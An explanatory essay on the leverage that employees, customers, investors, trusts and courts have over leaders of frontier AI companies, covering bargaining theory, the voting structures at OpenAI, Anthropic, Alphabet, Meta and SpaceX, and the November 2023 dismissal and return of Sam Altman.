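# How employees, customers and governments can constrain or remove the leaders of frontier AI companies

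## What it means to have leverage over a company's leader

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The group is small and includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. At each company, the chief executive and a few others decide what to build, how long to test a model before release and whom to sell it to. These are the leaders whom employees, customers and governments sometimes try to stop.

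Owners can sometimes overrule or dismiss a leader. Whether anyone else can stop one depends largely on what the company needs from other people. It needs revenue, researchers and engineers with rare skills, and enormous computing capacity, much of which it buys or rents. It also needs governments to let it build, sell and export. The people who meet these needs can refuse to do so. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes a 2019 interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that researchers should "vote with their feet", because there were not enough of them to go around.

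### Leverage, authority and influence

Belfield studied how AI researchers and technology workers pressed their employers and governments between 2013 and 2019. The study uses the definition of bargaining power in Dau-Schmidt and Ellis's *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions*, which is the "ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree", together with the ability to avoid or absorb one's own costs when there is no agreement. Leverage over a leader is bargaining power where the leader is the other side. An engineer whose departure would delay a model by months still has little leverage if she cannot afford to lose her salary and the chief executive knows it.

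Directors with legal authority to dismiss a chief executive can do so by a binding vote, without having to threaten the company with a loss, as people who rely on leverage must. A government has both authority and leverage. It can forbid a sale, which is authority, or take its own business to a competitor, which is leverage that any large customer has.

Influence is weaker than leverage. A safety researcher who talks the chief executive out of a release has influenced the decision, but she had no leverage if the chief executive could have refused without consequence. Such persuasion may well be the most common check. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) reports that, according to colleagues at AI companies, employees commonly raise ethical concerns in project meetings, though this leaves little documentation.

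Leverage differs from public accountability, which means that leaders must answer to the people their decisions affect. Leverage belongs to whoever has something the company needs, and those people may be few and unrepresentative. Future generations have none, and Cihon, Schuett and Baum leave them out of their survey of actors because AI may affect them but they cannot influence the companies. People can also use leverage for good or bad causes. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, compare an activist campaign to extortion because it leaves the target worse off whether or not the target gives in. Employees can use the same means to make a leader slow down or take more risk, or to stop directors from dismissing a leader the employees like.

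### Exit, voice and dependence

The responses available to dissatisfied people are usually described using the economist Albert Hirschman's terms "exit" and "voice". Exit means leaving, as when an employee resigns or a subscriber cancels. Voice means trying to "change, rather than escape from" a bad state of affairs (Hirschman 1970, quoted in Belfield), and includes argument, petitions, refusals to do particular work, and bargaining. Selmani Herab (2025) points out in *The Role of NGOs in Corporate Governance* that shareholders face the same choice. They can sell their shares, or they can stay and file proposals and vote against management.

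Employees' objections usually carry more weight when they could quit. If people who could leave tomorrow sign a petition, the leader has to consider that they might. If the signers have nowhere else to go, the leader can refuse with less risk of losing them. But employees who resign give up this leverage, because they no longer hear about the next decision and cannot object to it from inside.

All this assumes that the group can afford to go. Jeff Frooman, a management scholar, built a theory around that condition in 1999, which the online guide *Stakeholder Influence* summarises. A company needs resources such as labour, loans and custom, and whoever supplies one has two ways of using it. They can withhold the resource, as strikers and boycotters do. Or they can go on supplying it and attach conditions to its use. A group that does not depend on the company can walk away, so it can withhold.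 A group that does depend on the company will tend to attach conditions. If the company does not depend on the group at all, the group has to work through an ally on whom the company does depend. Applied to AI companies, with examples made up for illustration, the theory gives four cases:

| | The company needs the group | The company does not need the group |
|---|---|---|
| **The group can do without the company** | It withholds directly: a sought-after researcher resigns | It asks an ally to withhold: campaigners urge subscribers to cancel |
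| **The group needs the company** | It attaches conditions directly: a large customer with products built on one company's model writes limits into the contract | It asks an ally to attach conditions: data labellers whom the company could easily replace ask a large customer to insist on better working terms |

Frooman's own example was a boycott of StarKist tuna. The Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, called for it in January 1988 because the nets used to catch StarKist's tuna were also killing more than 100,000 dolphins a year. The institute supplied nothing that StarKist needed, but StarKist depended on shoppers' money, and the television networks showed those shoppers a video of dolphins dying in the nets. According to Danaher and Mark's account of the campaign, StarKist's owner, H.J. Heinz, gave in on 12 April 1990 and promised to sell only dolphin-safe tuna within three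 months. Its two main rivals followed within hours. StarKist in turn made its purchases conditional on suppliers no longer using the nets.

The evidence moderately supports the theory. In *Stakeholder Influence Strategies* (2005), Hendry put six propositions drawn from it to 28 representatives of four environmental organisations. She found some support for all six but judged the model too simple to describe the alliances such groups form. In *Building Chains and Directing Flows* (2008), Zietsma and Winn show what the theory leaves out, using 69 interviews and about 5,000 newspaper articles on a 24-year conflict over clearcut logging in British Columbia. Protesters who blockaded logging roads got on television but had little effect on the largest forest company, which could obtain a court injunction against them. Groups in the conflict built what Zietsma and Winn call influence chains, in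 which one party presses a second to press a third. A target can send the pressure back along the chain by persuading the parties in the middle to press the activists. The head of an AI company can do this too, by rallying customers or staff against the critics.

### When a leader gives in

Dependence explains which threats a group can make. It does not explain which ones succeed, and for that a little arithmetic helps. Baron and Diermeier model a campaign as an offer: accept the demand and receive a reward, or refuse and suffer harm. Write π(x₀) for the company's profit under its current practice, π(x_D) for its profit after accepting the demand, r for the reward and h for the harm. The company concedes if

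π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h

or, after moving the terms around, if the harm and the reward together are at least as large as the profit it gives up. In a footnote Baron and Diermeier allow for activists who may fail to raise the money for their campaign, and multiply both r and h by the probability that they succeed. Letting that probability stand for every kind of doubt about the threat, and dropping the reward, gives a simpler test. A leader concedes when

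**probability that the group carries out the threat × loss it would cause > cost of conceding.**

The probability that counts is the leader's own estimate, which may be wrong.

Take an example in which all the numbers are invented. An AI company is about to sign a contract that would bring in $300 million of profit. Two hundred engineers object and say that they will resign if it signs. Their departure would delay the next model and cost the company $1 billion. The chief executive puts the chance that they would really go at 40%. The expected loss is 0.4 × $1 billion, or $400 million, which is more than the contract is worth, so the chief executive drops it. The break-even point is 30%. Now change one thing at a time, starting each time from the original case:

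| What changes | Expected loss that conceding would avoid | Cost of conceding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% × $1,000m = $400m | $300m | Concedes |
| The engineers work on a minor product | 40% × $200m = $80m | $300m | Refuses |
| The company can replace them quickly | 40% × $500m = $200m | $300m | Refuses |
| Only 50 of the 200 are willing to go | 40% × $250m = $100m | $300m | Refuses |
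| They hear of the contract only after the company has signed | $400m | $600m, with penalties for breaking it | Refuses |
| Their demand is vague, and conceding has only an even chance of ending the dispute | Half of $400m = $200m | $300m | Refuses |
| The chief executive thinks they are probably bluffing | 20% × $1,000m = $200m | $300m | Refuses |

A group has leverage over a company's leader when the company depends on the group and cannot easily replace it, and when the group's members act together, learn of the decision in time, ask for something definite and make a threat that the leader believes. These general conditions follow from the changes above and overlap with Belfield's five factors for employees. Real cases are messier than the table because the conditions affect each other.

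Dependence and replaceability both affect leverage by changing the size of the loss. *Reverse the Lens, Set Focus on the Followers*, a theoretical paper on leadership, proposes that employees have more influence over a manager the more their skills are specific to the firm. That is plausible, but skills that only one employer values also make it harder to leave. Much of what AI researchers know, by contrast, is useful to rival developers, so they can leave easily and their employer can look for substitutes at its rivals.

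Both sides can also prepare for a dispute. *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats*, which models disputes whose costs change over time, gives the examples of a company building up thirty days of stock before a strike deadline or planning to hire replacement workers, and a union arranging strike pay. An AI company's finished models are something like a stockpile, because they can keep earning money after the people who trained them have left. But Belfield thought in 2020 that technology companies' products needed so much maintenance that managers could not easily sit out a dispute with their staff. Both are probably true over different periods, with the company losing little in the first weeks and much more once competitors pull ahead.

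Coordination is hardest for customers. One person who cancels a subscription has no noticeable effect on a large company and loses a useful product, so a customer who weighs the two will stay. Esade's *Can individual consumers determine the success of a boycott?* reports a more hopeful argument from the researcher Hahn, that people with a strong sense of reciprocity will join anyway and can sustain a boycott through its difficult early stage. Even on Hahn's account, campaign organisations have to coordinate the boycott. The table also oversimplifies coordination by assuming that a quarter of the engineers cause a quarter of the damage. Losing five people who understand a critical system might hurt a company more than losing fifty who don't.

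A demand needs to be definite because a leader has little reason to concede unless the pressure will then end. In Baron and Diermeier's model, the activist must be able to promise to stop once the target has complied. Without that promise, a company that improves its conduct in advance only faces a further demand from a higher starting point, so it has no reason to improve. An activist can easily make this promise about a demand like "Do not sign this contract", but not about "Act responsibly", because nobody can say when the leader has done it. A group also has more leverage when it asks a company not to begin something that needs the group's cooperation. Belfield describes AI employees as a possible "veto player" on military work, meaning a party whose agreement a change requires, and suggests that managers and the US government had assumed they were the only two players.

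### Making a threat believable

Carrying out most threats would also hurt the people making them, and the leader knows it. Suppose that each of the 200 engineers would forfeit shares worth $2 million by resigning (again an invented figure). The chief executive might reasonably guess that most of them will stay. If a competitor then offers to make up the loss, the demand and the potential harm to the company stay the same, but the chief executive's estimate of the chance that the engineers will resign may rise from 20% to 40%, enough to change the decision. Pantsios and Polachek (2017) get a similar result from a model of strikes in which each side decides whether to hold out. The union becomes less likely to hold out as it loses more by striking. They also cite the economist John Hicks's observation that a union which never strikes may lose the ability to mount a serious strike.

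Organisations that campaign for a living can build a reputation for carrying out their threats. The Rainforest Action Network, one of Baron and Diermeier's main examples, expected a campaign to run for three to five years at $1 million a year, and kept up one against two Mitsubishi companies for eight years although success looked unlikely early on. When it wanted the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old-growth forests, it went first to retailers with well-known brands. Home Depot gave in to its demands, and Lowe's then did the same before the network had run any advertisements against it. Employees who organise once, over one decision, have no such record, so they have to make their threat credible in other ways, such as signing their names or already having other job offers.

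Some leaders will refuse to give in even when conceding would hurt their company less than resisting. Baron and Diermeier call targets that reject coercion on principle "recalcitrant", so the activists in their model look for targets that are likely to give in. The Rainforest Action Network chose Ford over General Motors for its climate campaign partly because Ford's chief executive seemed sympathetic, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. If activists choose among AI companies in the same way, the company whose leader talks most about safety may face more pressure than one whose leader does not care about it.

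Competitors also affect how much a company loses by conceding. If it gives up a profitable line of work while its rivals continue, it loses the profit and some of its competitive position. Leaders have less to lose by agreeing to a demand if they expect their rivals to face it too. After Citigroup accepted the Rainforest Action Network's terms on lending, its chief executive offered to telephone the next two banks on the network's list and urge them to do the same.

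### Why removal takes a second step

Removing a leader is different from changing one decision. Suppose the engineers now demand that the chief executive resign. The expected loss to the company is still $400 million, but resigning would mean losing office, standing and future pay, so the chief executive has a strong reason to let the company take the loss instead. Unless the chief executive agrees to go, the threat has to persuade whoever has the legal power to dismiss the chief executive or to replace the directors who can.

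*Boomerang Politics* (den Hond and de Bakker, 2012) describes how protesters who fail to persuade their ultimate target press a different party that can influence it. In one case, IHC Caland, a Dutch supplier to the oil industry, took a contract in Burma in 1998, when the country was under military rule. Talks with the company failed, and it accepted a second contract the next year. Campaigners turned to public opinion, political parties and some of the company's financiers. In 2003 a new chief executive announced that the company would take no further contracts in Burma. For people who want to remove the head of an AI company, the intermediate party is normally the board.

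Directors then make a similar calculation. In the invented case, suppose dismissing the chief executive would cost the company $250 million in disruption and the search for a successor. That is less than $400 million, so they go ahead. But loyal employees also have leverage, which can protect the leader. If another group of employees would leave with the chief executive, and the directors estimate the total cost of dismissal at $900 million, they keep the chief executive and risk losing the 200 engineers.

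Some company leaders control a majority of the shareholder votes themselves. When Cihon, Schuett and Baum wrote, the founders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, held a majority of the votes without owning a majority of the shares, and Facebook had a similar arrangement. Outsiders can still make a decision damaging to such a company, but it has no independent board majority that might conclude the company would be better off without its leader.

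### What earlier surveys leave unmeasured

Cihon, Schuett and Baum wrote the broadest academic survey of who can change an AI company's conduct. They identify three types of people inside the company (managers, workers and investors) and six types of outside actor (business partners and competitors, industry consortia, nonprofit organisations, the public, the media and governments). Pressure succeeded in some of their cases and failed in others. Google left a Pentagon drone-imagery project in 2018 after press coverage and staff protests. In the same year, Microsoft kept bidding for a military cloud contract despite an open letter from employees. About 6,000 Amazon workers failed to stop the company from selling AI for oil extraction. Later, more informal lists for people who want to make AI safer add detail on chip suppliers, cloud providers and the supply of new recruits. Neither the survey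 nor the lists estimates how much each source of pressure could achieve.

Cihon, Schuett and Baum say their survey is qualitative, relies partly on a convenience sample of cases and does not measure all the "hills and valleys". It lacks the measurements that the concession test needs to judge a group's leverage: what the company stood to lose, how likely its leaders thought that loss was, and what they would have given up by conceding.

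Even when a campaign clearly gets what it wanted, it can be hard to tell who caused the change. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union campaigned against Amazon's sale of facial recognition to the police, and hundreds of employees signed a letter opposing it. Shareholder resolutions followed in 2019 and 2020. All of these efforts failed. Then, during the 2020 protests over the killing of George Floyd, IBM withdrew from the market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling to police forces soon after. Cihon, Schuett and Baum think the earlier campaign may have made these decisions more likely. That is reasonable, but the sequence of events is equally consistent with Amazon ignoring its critics until public opinion changed.

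Leverage can be hard to see from outside a company because a threat that works completely never has to be carried out. If campaigners had not talked about their threat against Lowe's, the company would seem to have simply changed its mind. Leaders can also act before anyone makes a demand. In a worked example of Baron and Diermeier's model, a company can head off a campaign by changing its practice less than half as far as the activists would have demanded. The public record therefore consists mostly of fights in which someone misjudged the other side or refused to bend, and leaders of AI companies may have given way at other times without outsiders hearing about it.

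## Who can legally remove the head of an AI company

In a US company, the board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them by majority vote, usually without giving a reason. An employment contract may entitle the departing executive to a large payment, but rarely to keep the job. Shareholders elect the directors, so they can remove a chief executive indirectly by electing directors who will do it. Delaware law, which governs most large US companies, normally lets the holders of a majority of the votes remove a director at any time. The main exception is a staggered board, where only some seats come up for election each year and shareholders generally need a cause, such as misconduct, to remove a director early.

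Courts intervene only in narrow cases. A Delaware judge can decide who holds a board seat when two factions both claim it. A judge can also remove a director who has been convicted of a felony or found disloyal to the company, if the company or a shareholder acting on its behalf asks. Judges seldom intervene over a risk that a leader took with the directors' good-faith approval.

Only the directors, whoever elects them, and regulators with the power to bar executives have a formal say. Employees and customers can only put pressure on the directors or those who elect them. A nonprofit foundation elects OpenAI's directors, a trust elects most of Anthropic's, and one or two founders elect those at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX.

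### How a founder outvotes everyone else

Super-voting shares carry many votes each, often ten, while the shares that the public buys carry one. Suppose a founder owns a fraction s of a company's shares, each with k votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote. The founder's portion of the votes is then

ks / (ks + 1 − s),

which is more than half whenever s is greater than 1/(k + 1). With ten votes a share the threshold is 1/11, so a founder who owns just over 9.1% of the company can outvote the owners of the other 90.9%.

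Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owned about 13.6% of its shares in 2025, nearly all of them with ten votes each. Putting s = 0.136 and k = 10 into the formula gives 1.36 / (1.36 + 0.864), or about 61% of the votes, so he would win even if every other shareholder voted against him. His ten-vote shares would convert to one-vote shares when sold, and he could sell about a third of his holding before losing his majority. At the 2019 annual meeting, a proposal to replace him as chair with an independent director failed even though roughly two-thirds of the votes cast by outside investors supported it. Meta's directors could legally vote to dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them with directors who would reinstate him.

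Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together had about 52% of the votes in 2025 with only about 6% of the shares, because nearly half of Alphabet's shares carry no votes. Neither founder has a majority alone, and neither is the chief executive. The chief executive can lose the job if the founders agree on it. If they disagree, the other shareholders hold the deciding votes. DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet and has no separate shareholders its head could appeal to. Alphabet's management can replace the head of DeepMind without a shareholder vote, as it can the head of any other division.

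Elon Musk had about 79% of the votes and about 42% of the equity at SpaceX in 2025. Both figures changed when SpaceX took over xAI, his AI company, in February 2026, but he would have lost his majority of the votes only if that deal and any later share issues had cut his voting power by more than a third. As at Meta, the chief executive can replace the board.

Investors dislike unequal voting rights but keep buying shares in companies that have them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Across all industries the share was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Ritter also found that technology companies with unequal votes had beaten comparable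 stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with equal votes had trailed by 2.4. Founders with the most promising companies can probably demand the most votes, so this does not prove that founder control improves a company, but it helps to explain why investors rarely penalise founders for keeping control.

### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI's commercial business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the foundation owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove all of its directors. The foundation's control comes from a special right over the board rather than from its minority stake, and OpenAI confirmed that right in an agreement with California's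 attorney general.

The OpenAI Foundation can remove Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, by replacing the company's directors with people willing to dismiss him. The foundation's own directors fill vacancies on their board themselves, and nobody outside the foundation elects them. Microsoft and OpenAI's other investors can threaten to withhold money or business, but they cannot vote the foundation's directors out.

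Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so if the foundation considered replacing that board, those directors would be judging themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She still thinks the arrangement is better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly giving grants. A few foundation directors have no vote on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board as a nonvoting observer.

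The safety committee can constrain Altman without removing him. Under OpenAI's rules, Altman or someone acting for him makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. But the committee, which belongs to the nonprofit, can halt the release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Halting one release is a much easier decision for the committee than dismissing the chief executive would be for the whole board.

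### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides the power to elect directors between two groups, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before its stock market listing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the board, currently four of seven seats. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

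Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust well before its founders got extra votes. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a special class of shares, Class T, that lets the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Anthropic says it tied the increases to dates and to the amount of money it had raised. Before the listing, Anthropic's leaders had never had more votes per share than other holders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

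The founders' votes come from a single Class F share owned by a company they own together. The share pays no dividends, and issuing more stock cannot reduce its 50.1% of the general vote. The public buys Class A shares, which together can never carry more than 49.9%. Lichtenberg reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. That implies roughly 17 billion shares in total, of which the seven founders own about 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the founders with about 2% of Anthropic and the same 50.1% of the general vote.

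This differs from Zuckerberg's position because Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot cast the Class F votes alone. If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders then vote 70 to 30 against a director, the Class F votes also split 70 to 30 and the director loses. Public shareholders can therefore decide a general vote only when fewer than four of the seven founders agree. The Class F share lapses after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, which would require five of them to leave.

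None of this affects the trust's four seats. Four directors are a majority of seven, so if the trust's directors all agreed, they could dismiss Amodei over the objections of the other three. If they were unwilling, the trustees could replace them first. For part of 2026, however, the trust's directors could not have dismissed him alone. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) points out in a post, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, that one of the four seats had been empty since a resignation in May and that the trust had not filled it by early October. That left three directors from the trust and three others, and a motion to dismiss the chief executive fails on a tie. The trust could have appointed a fourth director, but leaving the seat empty for months suggests that it was not preparing for a confrontation.

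Anthropic's founders and employees may also be able to overrule the trust together, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Employees receive a special class of shares with votes on a few matters. If he is right, they are an exception to the rule that staff have no legal part in these decisions. Their votes could protect a leader whom the trust wanted to remove, but employees cannot use them to start a removal.

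Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic but hold mostly non-voting shares. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that documents filed with the prospectus cap Amazon's stake at 12% and let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google could use that right to push Anthropic to sell more, but it has no say in who runs the company.

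The table covers the five companies. The percentages for Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are for 2025, and the SpaceX figures predate the company's takeover of xAI.

| Company | Who elects most of the directors | Voting power | Ownership | Who could make a dismissal last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Elects all directors | 26% | The foundation's directors |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | None | The trust, unless founders and employees can overrule it |
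| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | About 52% of votes | About 6% | The two founders, if they agree |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% of votes | About 14% | Only Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 79% of votes | About 42% | Only Musk |

### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the listing process forced the company to explain publicly how it is run. Weeks earlier, loops had to work out by elimination that the trust must have appointed one of the directors, Chris Liddell. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block major company decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. The prospectus came out four days later. As a listed company, Anthropic must also publish regular accounts and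 reports on executive pay and large shareholders, and investors can sue if it misleads them. OpenAI is still private and has to publish far less, which Aprill says makes it hard to know how well the company is governed.

A stock market listing also makes it easier to sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can bring such a suit, even if the company's products harm other people. At a private company they need at least 2% of the shares between them, but at a listed company shares worth $2 million are enough. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report that KSL published before Anthropic's listing, put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion, 2% of which is $30 billion. Campaigners could plausibly raise $2 million. They would still have to prove that the directors had failed to balance the company's interests, and a court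 that agreed would be more likely to order the directors to reconsider a decision than to dismiss anyone.

The new shareholders vote every year but have little power to remove anyone. Anthropic warned buyers of its Class A shares that they would generally be unable to change the result of any vote, including the election of directors. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is also exempt from some Nasdaq rules, such as the one requiring independent directors to choose board candidates. KSL reports that the company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that chooses them. If the Class F share lapses, the board will become staggered, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Public shareholders would then have more votes that could affect the result, but they would need longer to replace the directors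 they elect, and the trust would still choose the majority of the board.

Shareholders can sell their stock, and a falling share price could worry leaders who own a lot of it, but neither puts a new person in charge. The listing did more to expose Anthropic's leaders to scrutiny than to make them removable, and it came with a voting majority that the founders had not had before.

### Musk's attempt to go through the courts

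Someone with no vote can still ask a judge to intervene. Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and later accused Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company of abandoning its charitable purpose to make money. He claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) describes the case as a $150 billion lawsuit. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping by investing $10 billion in 2023.

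The case depended on when the three-year limit for suing had begun. OpenAI argued that Musk sued too late, because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company had existed since 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until the 2023 investment led OpenAI to remove its cap on investors' profits. According to the Daily Journal, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to end the case on this point before trial, because the two sides disputed facts that a jury should settle.

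In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. They found for Microsoft on the same ground. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the jury's role was advisory. The judge still accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. Appeal courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, such as when Musk learned of the alleged breach.

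The court had split the trial into stages, starting with liability. Because Musk lost at that stage, the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its obligations or what Altman would have had to give up if it had. The result therefore leaves open whether a judge would ever force out the head of an AI company for betraying a charitable mission. The case shows how slow and uncertain this route is, even for the world's richest man, who, as a founder and donor, had a far better claim to be heard than an ordinary member of the public. Musk also runs a competitor, so a victory that weakened OpenAI's leaders could have helped SpaceX's AI business whether or not it helped the public.

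### Is a trust or nonprofit a stronger check than shareholders?

Supporters of Anthropic's and OpenAI's structures can point out that Anthropic's trust elects four of the company's seven directors and the OpenAI Foundation elects all of OpenAI's, while Meta's outside shareholders hold only 39% of the votes and would lose even if they all agreed. A few trustees can also meet and decide in a day, whereas thousands of investors need an organised campaign. The trustees do not profit when the company does. Shareholders do, so they have much more reason to dismiss a leader who loses money by delaying a dangerous model than one who makes money by releasing it. If the worry is that leaders will take too much risk for profit, it makes sense to give the power of removal to people who do not share in the profit.

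Skeptics can argue that trustees have little reason to use their power because, unlike shareholders, they lose nothing when a company is badly run. According to loops, Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve Anthropic's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people for such a job "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

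The trust also has no authority over strategy or daily management and acts mainly by choosing directors and giving advice, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus. To judge whether a model was too dangerous to release, trustees would need technical knowledge and good information from the managers whose work they were judging. At the time of the October filing, the four serving trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Anthropic had listed AI safety among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none had made a career in it. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

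The trust's supporters are right that it provides a stronger legal check than companies like Meta and SpaceX have, since outside shareholders there cannot remove the leader. Their case is weaker against a company with equal votes and no controlling founder, where shareholders can replace the whole board and the chief executive has no say in who the shareholders are. The trust might act faster and care more about safety, but it depends more heavily on a few people whom the founders helped to choose. It is known only to have appointed directors, which is little evidence of whether it would dismiss a founder.

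OpenAI's nonprofit board had clear legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and did so in November 2023. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

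## Employees who resign or threaten to resign

OpenAI's employees secured Sam Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023 by threatening to resign together. No other group of employees has had as much effect on who runs a frontier AI company, but they used their leverage to restore a leader rather than remove one.

### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November, Sam Altman joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel, where he was waiting to watch a Formula One race. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, told him he was fired. Altman asked how he could help. This account comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as retold in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志.

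Four of the board's six members, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, voted to dismiss Altman, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Altman and Greg Brockman, who was both the company's president and the board's chair, took no part in the decision. The four announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", removed Brockman as chair and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that evening, as did three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, who is now OpenAI's chief scientist.

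Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed the directors to reverse the decision. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the dismissal only when it happened. He later testified that he had tried to hire Altman and Brockman to keep them from starting a new company or joining Google or Elon Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the court, as reported in Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Hours later, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

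On Monday the employees published a letter to the board demanding that every director resign and that Altman and Brockman return. Otherwise, they wrote, they might leave for the new Microsoft group, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for all of them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed. Particle News, a news aggregator, puts the share at 95%. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, although he had announced Altman's removal himself three days before.

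Late on Tuesday, San Francisco time, OpenAI said that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The employees had won most of what they asked for. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024, after a law firm's review concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

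### What the directors knew and the staff did not

Because the directors barely explained themselves, other people guessed at their reasons. Business school professors Michael Wade and David Bach wrote in IMD's *OpenAI* (2023) that the board had apparently wanted to slow AI development, perhaps because of a research breakthrough. Nadella suspected "jealousies".

Testimony in Musk's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that the directors' main complaint was that they could not rely on what Altman told them. RTÉ reports that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering 52 pages of evidence about Altman for other directors. He accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AI, so Wade and Bach were right that safety was also involved.

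Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that his claim was untrue. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports that she answered "Not always" when lawyers asked whether she had found Altman honest with her by the autumn of 2023.

But Murati signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Sutskever has said he reversed his own position because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what the staff thought of Altman. Some signers admired him, some probably feared for their jobs and shares, and at least two had complained about him to the board. Most of the others had never seen the evidence against him.

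The directors could have made a better case. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Sutskever still stands by the decision to dismiss Altman, but he criticised his colleagues for rushing it, for their inexperience and for taking poor legal advice. If the board had told the staff on Friday about the claim that Altman had misled Murati over a safety review, and Murati had confirmed it, fewer people might have signed Monday's letter threatening to resign. It might also have made no difference, since the staff had other reasons to want Altman back.

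### Why the threat worked

The decision was up to the directors, so the concession test depends on how likely they thought the employees were to leave, how much damage that would do, and how bad it would be to give in. All the general conditions for leverage were present.

| Condition | OpenAI, 20–21 November 2023 |
|---|---|
| The company depends on the group | The signers included most of the people who built and ran its models |
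| It cannot easily replace them | Hiring and training hundreds of specialists would have taken many months |
| The members act together | More than 700 people signed within about a day |
| They act in time | Shear had only just taken over, so the board could still reverse its decision |
| The demand is definite | Reinstate Altman and Brockman, and replace the directors |
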